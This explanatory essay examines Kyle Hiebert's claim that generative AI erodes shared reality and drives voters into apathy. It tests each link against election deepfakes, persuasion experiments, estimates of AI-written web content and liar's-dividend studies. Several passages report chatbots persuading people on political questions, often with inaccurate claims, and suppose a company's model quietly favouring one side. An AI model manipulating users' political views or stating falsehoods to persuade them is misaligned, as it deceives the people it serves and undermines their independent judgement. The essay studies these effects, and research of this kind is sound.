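# Kyle Hiebert's argument that generative AI fragments shared reality in democratic societies

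## Hiebert's argument, step by step

Kyle Hiebert, a political risk analyst, argues that generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request) could wear down trust among citizens of democracies and drive some of them out of politics. He made the case most directly in early 2024, at the start of a year in which about a quarter of the world's population was eligible to vote. In *Generative AI Risks Further Atomizing Democratic Societies*, Hiebert (2024) treated the fakes in recent election campaigns as the beginning of a larger loss of social cohesion across the Western world.

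He wrote the commentary for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. CIGI's other work on AI includes *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, on the armed forces, and *Generative AI, Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), on elections. TechTarget's author profile, *Kyle Hiebert*, describes him as an independent researcher and a contributing writer for CIGI. He earlier lived in Cape Town and Johannesburg as deputy editor of the Africa Conflict Monitor, and he is a consultant to African Futures, a programme of the Institute for Security Studies. He also seems to have written an article on African governments turning to China for security help, which the institute's *Africa Tomorrow* published in November 2026 under the name Kyle Volpi Hiebert.

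Before he turned to elections, Hiebert (2022) discussed another AI risk in *Are Lethal Autonomous Weapons Inevitable?*, the fear that weapons which select and attack targets without a human operator would let wars run at a scale and speed that people cannot follow. He is believed to have written *Democracies Are Dangerously Unprepared for Deepfakes* for CIGI that same year. By 2024, he was writing about voters struggling to keep up with the supply of fake pictures and voices.

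PYMNTS, a news company that covers payments and technology, published a shortened paraphrase of Hiebert's 2024 commentary on March 4, 2024. This section relies on that paraphrase, so the wording is not his, and any step that seems thinly supported may have had more support in the original.

Writers on this subject use several terms loosely, so this section defines them first. *Synthetic content* is any text, image, audio or video that comes wholly or largely from generative AI, whether or not it deceives anyone. A *deepfake* is synthetic audio, video or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Official usage can be broader. *Possibilities and Perils of Deepfake Technology* (Desjardins, 2022) quotes a US Government Accountability Office definition that includes any photo or recording that "seems real" but that someone has manipulated with AI. In *Future-Proofing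 Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, the civil society alliance CIVICUS uses *disinformation* to mean false or misleading information that someone creates and spreads on purpose. It becomes *misinformation* when people unaware of that purpose share it.

Hiebert thinks generative AI puts *shared reality* at risk, meaning the facts and trusted sources that citizens hold in common even when they disagree about policy. He also sees a risk of *atomization*, in which a public breaks up into individuals who no longer share information, institutions or political activity. This differs from *polarization*, in which political camps grow further apart in their opinions or dislike each other more. Many people in a polarized country can still vote, donate and march, but fewer do in an atomized one.

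### The five links

The argument runs as a chain:

1. Generative AI makes fakes cheap and plentiful.
2. Voters struggle to tell true from false.
3. Trust and social cohesion weaken.
4. Some voters give up on politics and retreat into AI-made entertainment.
5. Anti-democratic actors exploit the result.

Most of Hiebert's concrete examples belong to the first link in his argument. He opens with two campaigns from late 2023. In Slovakia, a fabricated audio clip circulated days before the vote. In the clip, a voice like that of the progressive candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to consider buying votes. Šimečka lost to a pro-Kremlin rival. (PYMNTS describes him as a presidential candidate, but the election was parliamentary.) In Argentina, the libertarian Javier Milei won the presidency after a campaign in which both sides used generative AI. Milei appeared as a lion protecting the nation. Supporters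 of his opponent, Sergio Massa, depicted Massa as Hollywood heroes and Milei as villains. Massa's campaign also posted a fabricated video of Milei promoting a legal market in human organs on Instagram, then removed it.

These examples are real, but only the Slovak audio and the organ-market video are deepfakes, and only they bear on whether voters can tell true from false. The lion and the film heroes are synthetic content used like campaign posters, and nobody would mistake a politician drawn as a lion for a photograph. The Argentine campaign does show how ordinary the tools had become by 2023, when a candidate's supporters could use them as readily as the candidate. Desjardins had already noted in 2022 that applications for making deepfakes, once open to a select few, were widely available online along with tutorials. CIVICUS says user-friendly generative AI platforms have made production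 easier, cheaper and faster still.

To support the claim that AI-generated content could be plentiful, Hiebert cites a forecast by Nina Schick, a technology commentator who wrote *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. She predicted that AI could generate as much as 90 percent of online content by 2025. Hiebert treats the exact path as uncertain, but uses the forecast to suggest a volume that no voter could check item by item. The figure is an upper bound and covers everything online, including product descriptions as well as forged speeches. It also measures what exists, which can be very different from what people look at. Whether the forecast came true is a question for the evidence on audiences.

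Hiebert supports the second link, that voters struggle to tell true from false, by reasoning that judging convincing fakes becomes daunting as they multiply. He cites no test of how well people do it. The Slovak clip doesn't show that voters were fooled, since a clip can circulate widely without most listeners believing it, and a candidate can lose for other reasons. A case from the war in Ukraine is evidence against his claim. In March 2022 a video appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to announce his surrender to Russia, and, as Desjardins recounts, social media users and platforms quickly declared it false and took it down. But a clip of a candidate for a regional assembly may not get the scrutiny given to one of a head of state at the centre of the world's attention. A voter who wants to check such a clip can rely on little beyond the reputation of whoever posted it and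 any available *provenance data*, which is information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how it was edited.

Voters can also fail at this task in two ways. They can accept a fake as genuine, which is deception, or reject something genuine as fake. The second error makes possible the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake when people know that convincing fakes exist. Hiebert's third link, the weakening of trust and cohesion, depends far more on this second error, because a person who falls for a forgery still believes in evidence.

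A made-up calculation, not Hiebert's own, shows why the volume of fakes might matter. Suppose a voter judges correctly four times out of five, with fakes and genuine items alike. If one item in ten is fake, about 97 percent of the items the voter judges genuine really are. If half are fake, the figure drops to 80 percent. If nine in ten are fake, the share in Schick's forecast, it drops to about 31 percent. The voter is equally good at spotting fakes in all three cases, but in the last has good reason to doubt nearly everything. The calculation assumes that all synthetic content is deceptive and that people meet content at random, and neither is close to true. Someone who gets most of their news from two outlets they trust probably sees few fakes, even if the rest of the internet is full of them. So the third link in the argument depends largely on whether people keep such outlets and, through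 them, some shared reality.

Hiebert presents this loss of cohesion as a forecast, and others made similar ones. A few months earlier, Kreps and Kriner (2023) had warned in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that generative AI could flood the media, the internet and even private correspondence, confusing voters and officials. In a brief published a year after his commentary, CIGI expected election disinformation to further erode trust in institutions. The brief relies on *personalization*, the tailoring of content to what is known about an individual, which the summary of Hiebert's argument does not mention. This agreement is some sign that informed people find the reasoning plausible, but it does not measure any loss of cohesion, and forecasts that share premises tend to share conclusions.

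In the fourth step, Hiebert goes further than most. Kreps and Kriner expect mounting mistrust to polarize the public, while Hiebert expects voter apathy. He argues that a growing number of people, tired of working out what is real, may drop out of political life and take refuge in the instant and endless escapism that generative AI programs offer. He presents this only as a possibility and gives no example of it. He does not cite either the Slovak or the Argentine campaign as a case of voters staying home.

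This link combines two possible reasons for withdrawing from politics: fatigue from judging one doubtful clip after another, and entertainment good and plentiful enough to crowd politics out. Either could operate alone. A person might drift away from politics because a chatbot or a stream of generated video is more fun, without ever having seen a political deepfake, in which case the first three links would play no part. An exhausted voter might also turn to something other than AI entertainment. The distinction matters for testing the claim, because a fall in political interest among heavy users of AI entertainment would support the entertainment explanation but would not be evidence for or against fatigue.

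The remaining step is exploitation, for which Hiebert gives an example of intent. In 2018 Steve Bannon, the former head of Breitbart News and a key figure in Donald Trump's rise to power, set out a strategy for influencing elections by manipulating the information environment. Hiebert considers this strategy emblematic of authoritarian populist movements worldwide. Engelsberg Ideas' *After the Eighth Great Power* cites Bannon's phrase for his approach to the media, "flood the zone". The method works through quantity, so no single story has to convince anybody. Journalists can check one false story in an afternoon, but they can't check fifty a day, and their readers lose any sense of which story deserves attention.

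In 2018 people had to write the fifty stories. Generative AI removes most of that labour, which ties the fifth link back to the first. The same essay in Engelsberg Ideas locates the danger in "pervasive doubt" and draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought the ideal subject of totalitarian rule was the person for whom the difference between fact and fiction no longer existed, rather than the convinced believer. In Arendt's day, producing that condition took a single relentless voice at the centre of power, whereas now the confusion can come from everywhere at once. This argument is the best available support for the step from distrust to exploitation, but it is a theory of how propaganda works. Bannon's remark shows that a political strategist wanted such a flood, but not that it had the effect he wanted.

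A later case supports this link but also complicates it. In 2026 the Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* described hundreds of fake clips that glorify Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. The article should not be counted as Hiebert's own. The clips show pop stars and Donald Trump endorsing Traoré, and crowds larger than the Pope's. According to the institute, such forgeries serve both to inflate a regime's popularity and to drown out scrutiny. Drowning out scrutiny is Bannon's method, but inflating popularity is old-fashioned persuasion, which works only if viewers believe what they see or enjoy it enough not to care. Withdrawal from elections also cannot explain much in Burkina Faso, where the rulers have banned political parties and abolished the electoral commission. Autocrats clearly exploit synthetic content,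 but it does not follow that they need a tired and apathetic public to do so.

### Changed votes and lost voters

Hiebert's argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI changes votes, as when someone sees a fake and switches candidates. Researchers test this by measuring a *persuasion effect*, the average change in attitude or vote intention that a message causes, compared with a control group that did not see it. The second claim is that AI makes people distrust what they see and withdraw.

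Hiebert's conclusion that societies atomize rests on the second claim, although he invites the first reading by opening with Šimečka's defeat after a clip appeared. Even if no deepfake had ever moved a vote from one candidate to another, voters could still have grown weary of judging deepfakes, and the third and fourth links would hold. If deepfakes instead moved millions of votes among citizens who followed the news closely and turned out in large numbers, that would be a disaster for democracy, but his forecast of apathy would be wrong.

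Legal writers distinguish these harms in much the same way. In *Deep Concern*, Wampler lists the character assassination of candidates, the loss of public trust in election institutions, and the liar's dividend as separate harms.

Withdrawal can also decide an election. If a hundred voters split evenly between two candidates and ten supporters of one stay home, the other wins by fifty to forty, though nobody has changed their mind. An experiment measuring which candidate people prefer would show no effect. CIVICUS therefore counts suppressing turnout, along with manipulating opinion, among the aims of electoral disinformation. That suppression is deliberate and targets particular people, whereas the apathy Hiebert describes is more diffuse and might reduce turnout among all candidates' supporters.

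Critics have mostly disputed the first claim. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, concludes that the influence of generative AI on elections has been "overblown", partly because mass persuasion is hard and because social and personal circumstances matter more in how people vote. Those reasons do little to weaken the claim about distrust. The paper's point that target audiences are difficult to reach is a stronger objection to that claim, since people who seldom see fakes have little to grow tired of. Hiebert's best reply would be that constantly hearing that fakes are everywhere may be enough to make people doubt a genuine recording, even if they never see a fake. In that case, some of the distrust would come from the warnings, including his own.

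The Journal of Democracy essay *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) urges observers to look beyond the 2024 elections to slower risks, including the further decline of already weakened sources of trustworthy information. It attributes that decline to economic trends in media and technology, whereas Hiebert focuses on the fatigue of individual voters. He expected the 2024 elections to give a preview of AI-filled politics. A single election can fairly test the claim about votes, but distrust and withdrawal build up over years and should be tracked through repeated surveys of trust, turnout, and the number of people who still follow the news.

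## Election deepfakes and whether AI changes votes

### The Slovak recording

Hiebert's opening example, Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, is also the best first test of whether AI changes votes. Two days before the election, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a prominent journalist. Both quickly called it a fake. By then the country had entered its pre-election silence period, when media may not discuss election developments, so news outlets could do little to correct the story. Progressive Slovakia lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had campaigned on ending military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators wondered whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

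In the official result, Smer won 22.9 percent of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18.0 percent, a gap of about 148,000 votes out of almost 3 million. For the clip alone to have produced that gap by moving people directly from one party to the other, about 74,000 people would have had to switch, since each switch changes the gap by two votes. That is 2.5 percent of everyone who voted, but 12 percent of those who would otherwise have chosen Progressive Slovakia. If only half of voters heard the clip, one in twenty of them would have had to switch within two days. If the clip made Progressive Slovakia's supporters stay home instead, the number needed doubles to 148,000, more than a fifth of the party's potential voters.

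Much of the suspicion came from exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point out that Fico's supporters, many of whom distrust institutions, were less willing to talk to pollsters. Exit polls also ask people how they have just voted, so their answers should already reflect any effect of a clip from two days earlier. A gap between the exit polls and the count is therefore better evidence of who answers pollsters than of the deepfake's effect.

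De Nadal and Jančárik explain Fico's victory mainly by conditions that existed before the clip. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, pro-Kremlin websites had been operating since at least 2010, and many voters were tired of the costs of the war in Ukraine. More than half the population already believed false stories about election manipulation. This made the country receptive to the recording, but it probably also limited how many votes the recording could change, since the people readiest to believe that Šimečka would rig an election were presumably not planning to vote for him.

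Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, proposes instead that the clip changed few minds but brought disenchanted voters out for Fico. This is reasonable, and it avoids the objection about people who already believed the worst of Šimečka. It would also be the reverse of the apathy that Hiebert predicts. But to change the result, the clip would have had to mobilize about 148,000 people, which is twice as many as would have had to switch and more than a fifth of Smer's total. Afifi had no data that could show whether the clip made people vote, and describes the analysis as "speculative and hypothetical". Nobody has shown that the recording decided the election, though it may have moved some votes.

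### Argentina and the open use of AI

The Argentine election supports the claim about votes even less. Javier Milei won the November 2023 runoff by roughly 55.7 percent to 44.3, so almost 6 percent of voters would have had to switch to change the result. The clearest deception of the campaign, the fabricated video about a market in human organs, targeted the winner. It also exaggerated a position voters could already associate with him, because in 2022 he had spoken of organ sales as just another market.

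The lions and film heroes should be counted separately because they deceived nobody. This open use of AI became common the following year. Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler's *AI-pocalypse Now?*, a review of elections through September 2024 for the Munich Security Conference (2024), describes candidates in Pakistan, Indonesia and India who used AI to speak in languages they did not know or to address voters from jail. Some parties used AI to recreate dead politicians. Most of this material was not meant to deceive.

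### The sceptical case

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay begin with evidence that political campaigns of any kind have little effect. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal impact. If that much professional advertising has little effect, using AI to produce more of it at lower cost should have little effect too.

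A fake also has no effect on people who never see it, and generative AI doesn't give people more time to view content. Simon and Altay argue that false stories were already plentiful and that the people who consume them mostly seek them out. Better quality may add little, because a real photograph with a false caption can already mislead people. The source matters more than the quality. Viewers will trust a grainy phone video shared by the BBC more than a polished one from an unknown account, because they trust the BBC to have checked it.

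De Nadal and Jančárik accept that alarm about deepfakes is overdone, but they doubt the claim that fakes reach few people. Much of the research on exposure covers a few countries where people trust the news more than Slovaks do, and it cannot measure what circulates on encrypted messaging. The Šimečka clip appears to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels. Fico kept silent about it, but other prominent politicians shared it, which gave it the kind of endorsement that Simon and Altay consider decisive. Simon and Altay's argument is therefore strongest where trusted outlets and politicians refuse to pass on fakes.

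Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supported the sceptics. Carr and Köhler compared results with polls and found no clear sign that AI had swung any election. In New Hampshire, up to 25,000 voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary, but the deception soon came to light. Carr and Köhler gave four reasons for the limited damage: regulation and company safeguards, caution among campaigners, voters' settled habits, and technology that was still no better than conventional trickery. Only voters' habits look durable, which is why they warned against complacency.

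Stuart Thompson and Steven Lee Myers read the same period differently, writing in *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025), a New York Times report republished in the Oman Observer, that AI had begun to affect election results. They relied partly on the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body in Switzerland, which documented 215 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and characterized AI's role as harmful in 69 percent of those cases. These figures don't measure whether AI changed votes.

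Their main example was Romania, where a court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after officials blamed a Russian influence operation that used AI. They called this the first major election in which AI played a decisive role. The role was decisive in that Romanians had to vote again, but the annulment rested on a judgment that someone had tainted the contest. Neither the court's decision nor the newspaper report shows how many votes came from AI-made material rather than from ordinary posts and heavy promotion.

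### Chatbots that argue

Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns ads and other one-way messages. Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, tested conversations with AI instead and found much bigger effects.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved participants an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position. The researchers estimated that a system combining everything that worked best would move people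 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The *Nature* study, by Lin and colleagues, came closer to an actual vote. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of that increase remained after a month. Scientific American reported larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest shift was among only 500 people, who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic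 drugs, a question that many voters had probably never considered. The effect was smallest in the US presidential race, where nearly everyone already had an opinion.

Personalization contributed little. The *Science* team gave some models a participant's own explanation of their views, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the American candidate experiment, the models did adapt their arguments to each person's stated preferences, so the 2 to 3 points already include any gain from tailoring. Simon and Altay add that a campaign can now write a million different messages cheaply, but must still obtain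 good data on a million people and pay to reach each of them.

Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. The facts they supplied were often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to supply facts and evidence, down from 78 percent under other instructions.

The same research group has since tested chatbots against skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached, which suggests that its advantage comes from the volume of text it produces. Five to ten months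 later, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore gain little in a November election from conversations held in January unless it repeated them.

These results all measure what people say they think, not whether or how they vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the factual style that did so well on attitudes ranked last of eight for signatures. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signing rose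 mainly among those who already did. If elections work the same way, AI may be more useful for getting a party's own supporters to the polls than for winning over anyone else. However, signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is much easier than voting, and the study did not measure turnout.

### From a conversation to an electorate

These figures are not election forecasts, because everyone in the experiments had agreed to take part and nearly all were paid. The total shift in an electorate is roughly the share of voters reached, times the average effect on them, times the share of that effect that lasts until election day.

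Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, placed ads on Meta's platforms offering people one dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of 8,253 users who saw the ad, 73 (about 0.9 percent) typed at least two statements. In the team's survey experiment, a conversation about college tuition for undocumented immigrants raised support by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained at the follow-up. At these rates, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce around 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed minds.

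The table applies the formula to that case and to three invented ones, which use the effect from the American candidate experiment.

| Case | Share reached | Average effect | Share that lasts | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' paid ad | 0.9% | 13 points | 38% | 0.04 points |
| Same reach, presidential candidate | 0.9% | 3 points | one third | 0.01 points |
| One voter in ten, presidential candidate | 10% | 3 points | one third | 0.1 points |
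| Half of all voters, presidential candidate | 50% | 3 points | one third | 0.5 points |

A half-point shift can decide a close race, but producing one would take reaching half the electorate. Even these totals are probably too high. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a 100-point preference scale still votes the same way, so a three-point rise does not mean three extra votes per hundred people. Opposing campaigns can use the same tools, and their effects would partly cancel out. People who learn that a chatbot is partisan may also discount what it tells them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions and persuaded people less when they thought it was partisan.

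Reach is the number most likely to change. A campaign has to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company whose model favoured one side would not need to recruit users. Simon and Altay noted in 2025 that no AI company had announced plans to let parties deliver tailored messages through its system. This offers some reassurance about parties, but much less about the companies themselves or unintended bias.

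Cost is unlikely to stop campaigns from trying to persuade voters with chatbots. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. But they assumed that chatbots would work as well outside the survey as in it, and that video would keep only 1 percent of its experimental effect in the real world. The middle estimate for video among the experts they consulted was 14 percent, which would lower its cost to about $7 per persuaded voter and make it much cheaper than chatbots.

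### The record in 2026

American campaigns put most of their AI money into ordinary advertising, which can reach voters who have not agreed to a conversation. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) gave their running total in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the midterms, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle and that Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90 percent of the ads.

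The multiple is so large mainly because spending started so low. It implies that campaigns spent less than about $63,000 on such ads in 2024. Even $187 million is only a little over 1 percent of the more than $15 billion spent on the whole 2024 cycle. But campaigners had clearly lost the caution that Carr and Köhler observed in 2024. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times finding that Republicans used AI to place opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that over 70 percent of the AI videos carried no disclosure. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue.

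Republicans lost both houses of Congress, but they might have lost by more without the ads. Spending totals cannot show whether the ads worked either, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race. To isolate the effect of the AI-made scenes, researchers would need to show similar voters the same ad with and without them.

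## Distrust, withdrawal and the splitting of audiences

### How much of the web AI writes

Hiebert's forecast of apathy depends on synthetic content being plentiful. Nina Schick's forecast of a share of up to 90 percent in 2025 was far too high for written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and is corrected for the mistakes that AI detectors make. Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, put the share at 10 percent of English-language pages in July. Pew used one of the same detectors but did not correct for its errors, and the two teams chose pages differently, so the true figure is uncertain.

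AI's share of new writing is higher. Pew found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The marketing firm Graphite ran three AI detectors on a sample of English-language articles for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It found that about half of the newest ones were mostly written by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025.

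Writers sometimes exaggerate Graphite's findings. Fung, in *AI is Coming for Canada's Democracy*, a post for the campaign group OpenMedia, cites Graphite as evidence that AI generated 52 percent of all new written content published between 2020 and 2025. But the earlier Graphite study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, covered only English-language articles and lists. AI's share of those first passed half in November 2024, so its share over the whole period must have been much lower.

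Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of the web grew by 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025, up from 4.6, while Graphite found a plateau. Both can be right, because Graphite counts new articles and Visokay and colleagues count everything online. If AI writes half of all new pages, its share of the total will keep rising toward half as new pages are added.

These samples also give a page that nobody opens the same weight as the front page of a national newspaper, and a company can publish a thousand AI-written articles in a day without gaining a reader. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages from the sites least connected to the rest of the web, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6 percent of pages from the best-connected sites.

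Search results show a similar gap. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite checked the articles that Google returned for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. AI had written 14 percent of them, but only 7 percent of those ranked first. It had also written 18 percent of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. Graphite sells search marketing and may have an interest in showing that cheap AI articles do badly, but the pattern across the web's best-connected sites is similar. Neither team measured how many people read the pages. Axios added in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, so samples from it may undercount human writing.

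If 14 percent of all items were fake, the voter in the earlier calculation would be correct on 96 percent of the items they judged genuine. Even this estimate is too pessimistic, because most AI-written articles are not forgeries. The volume of AI text therefore gives readers little reason to doubt everything they see. It is weaker evidence about audio and video, which spread mainly on social platforms.

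### What 22 million views can prove

*Stolen Faces*, a study by Steel and colleagues (2026) for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, found 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that made deepfakes from videos of real influencers by altering their lips and giving them AI voices. Between August 7 and November 4, 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views and were mostly about Canada and its trade war with the United States. One American creator's video about dating became a talk about tariffs and Alberta's independence referendum. Of the videos built on real creators' footage, TikTok labelled only 4 percent as AI-generated.

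This is good evidence against the view that political deepfakes seldom find an audience. The accounts had only about 30,500 TikTok followers in Canada and the United States combined, so most of the views probably came from the platforms' recommendations rather than from people who sought out the accounts.

The videos drew about one view for every two Canadians, but the same user may account for dozens of views, and some viewers lived outside Canada. One invented story, about a 48-hour ultimatum from Donald Trump, drew 5.1 million views, nearly a quarter of the total. Most importantly, researchers cannot tell from the count whether people believed the videos, scrolled past them or became more suspicious of genuine news. To find out, they would have to know who saw the videos and survey those people before and after, along with similar people who did not see them.

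Steel and colleagues do not know what the network is for. The same creator appears to announce Canada's economic collapse in one clip and its promising future without the United States in another. Such conflicting messages would make little sense in a campaign to persuade Canadians of one position. The operators may be trying to sow confusion, but they may also be testing which videos draw the most views.

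### Doubt about genuine news

In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner explain why a flood of fakes might damage trust even if few people believe any particular one. When people cannot tell which items are false, they can protect themselves by believing nothing. Some voters may then tune out altogether, as Hiebert predicts. Kreps and Kriner expect the rest to rely more on party loyalty, which would increase polarization. Their reasoning is strongest if people treat all sources alike instead of turning to a newspaper they trust.

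Experiments support the claim that warnings can make people doubt genuine material. In two survey experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that people who received a warning became more likely to think that the political videos they watched were fake, including real ones. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reviews earlier research in which some groups were good at spotting deepfakes but still tended to reject real videos. These findings matter because warnings are common, and a survey cited in *Don't Panic Yet* found that 84 percent of people in eight countries were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content.

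People who doubt a video in a survey may still trust the news. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested for a loss of trust in the news among 17,199 readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. Half took a quiz on telling AI-generated pictures from real photographs and got only 28 percent of the answers right. The others had to name the countries where photographs were taken, which they found much easier.

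Readers who had just failed to recognize fakes in the AI quiz became much more worried about misinformation but only slightly less trusting. The quiz raised concern by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). It lowered trust in news outlets and platforms, including the newspaper itself, by 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the range to about the 48th percentile. The 2025 version of the paper put the drop at 0.1.

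The liar's dividend is a narrower kind of doubt, in which a particular person escapes blame. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal over a politician's offensive or embarrassing remarks, and some then read a false claim by the politician that the story was misinformation. When the scandal was reported in text, claims that stressed how hard it is to know what is true raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with no response, and claims that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In one study, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to about 33 percent.

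Lying about a video produced no clear gain in support in three of four tests. But the team ran the experiments in 2021 and 2022, when fewer people had seen a convincing deepfake. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a stronger effect in early 2024. In that study, 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched a real video of an American politician slurring through a speech. Politicians who falsely called the video a deepfake scored about 4.2 out of 7 for leadership ability, while those who apologized scored 3.0.

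That comparison probably exaggerates the reward for lying. An apology confirms the offence, so some of the gap comes from the damage done by confessing. The team estimated that only about a sixth of the gap arose because the lie made people think the video was manipulated. The participants also knew little about the politicians, whereas voters usually have other reasons to believe or doubt their own representatives.

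The lies did not reduce trust in the media as a whole in either set of experiments. This is evidence against a simple version of Hiebert's third link, in which each false claim that something is a deepfake makes people more cynical about everything. But a single lie in a survey is a weak test of what years of such lies might do.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a case study of Sudan, explains the public's reaction mainly by motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. People can then dismiss correct but unwelcome information as a possible deepfake and still accept whatever favours their own side. If most doubt works this way, it will divide a society into opposing camps more than it will isolate people from one another.

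### Do people withdraw?

Hiebert's most distinctive claim, that tired voters will leave politics for AI-made entertainment, has the least direct evidence. The German newspaper experiment is the closest test, because Campante and colleagues could track about 6,000 of the readers after the quiz. Readers who had struggled to spot AI images visited the newspaper's site 2.5 percent more often over the next three days than readers who had taken the other quiz. Five months later, they were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to still subscribe, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled.

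The researchers explain the extra visits by arguing that a reliable source becomes more valuable when the sources around it become less reliable, even if readers trust it slightly less than before. Encouragingly, the visits came largely from readers who had previously shown less interest in political coverage. But light readers of the newspaper did not visit more often. Of those who took the quizzes, 94 percent were already subscribers, while the people most likely to give up on the news may never have subscribed.

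A British experiment with a broader group found less reaction of any kind. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. On average, the AI image made little difference to whether people wanted the outlet's newsletter. Many could not correctly recall the picture's source afterwards, so they may not have noticed anything to object to.

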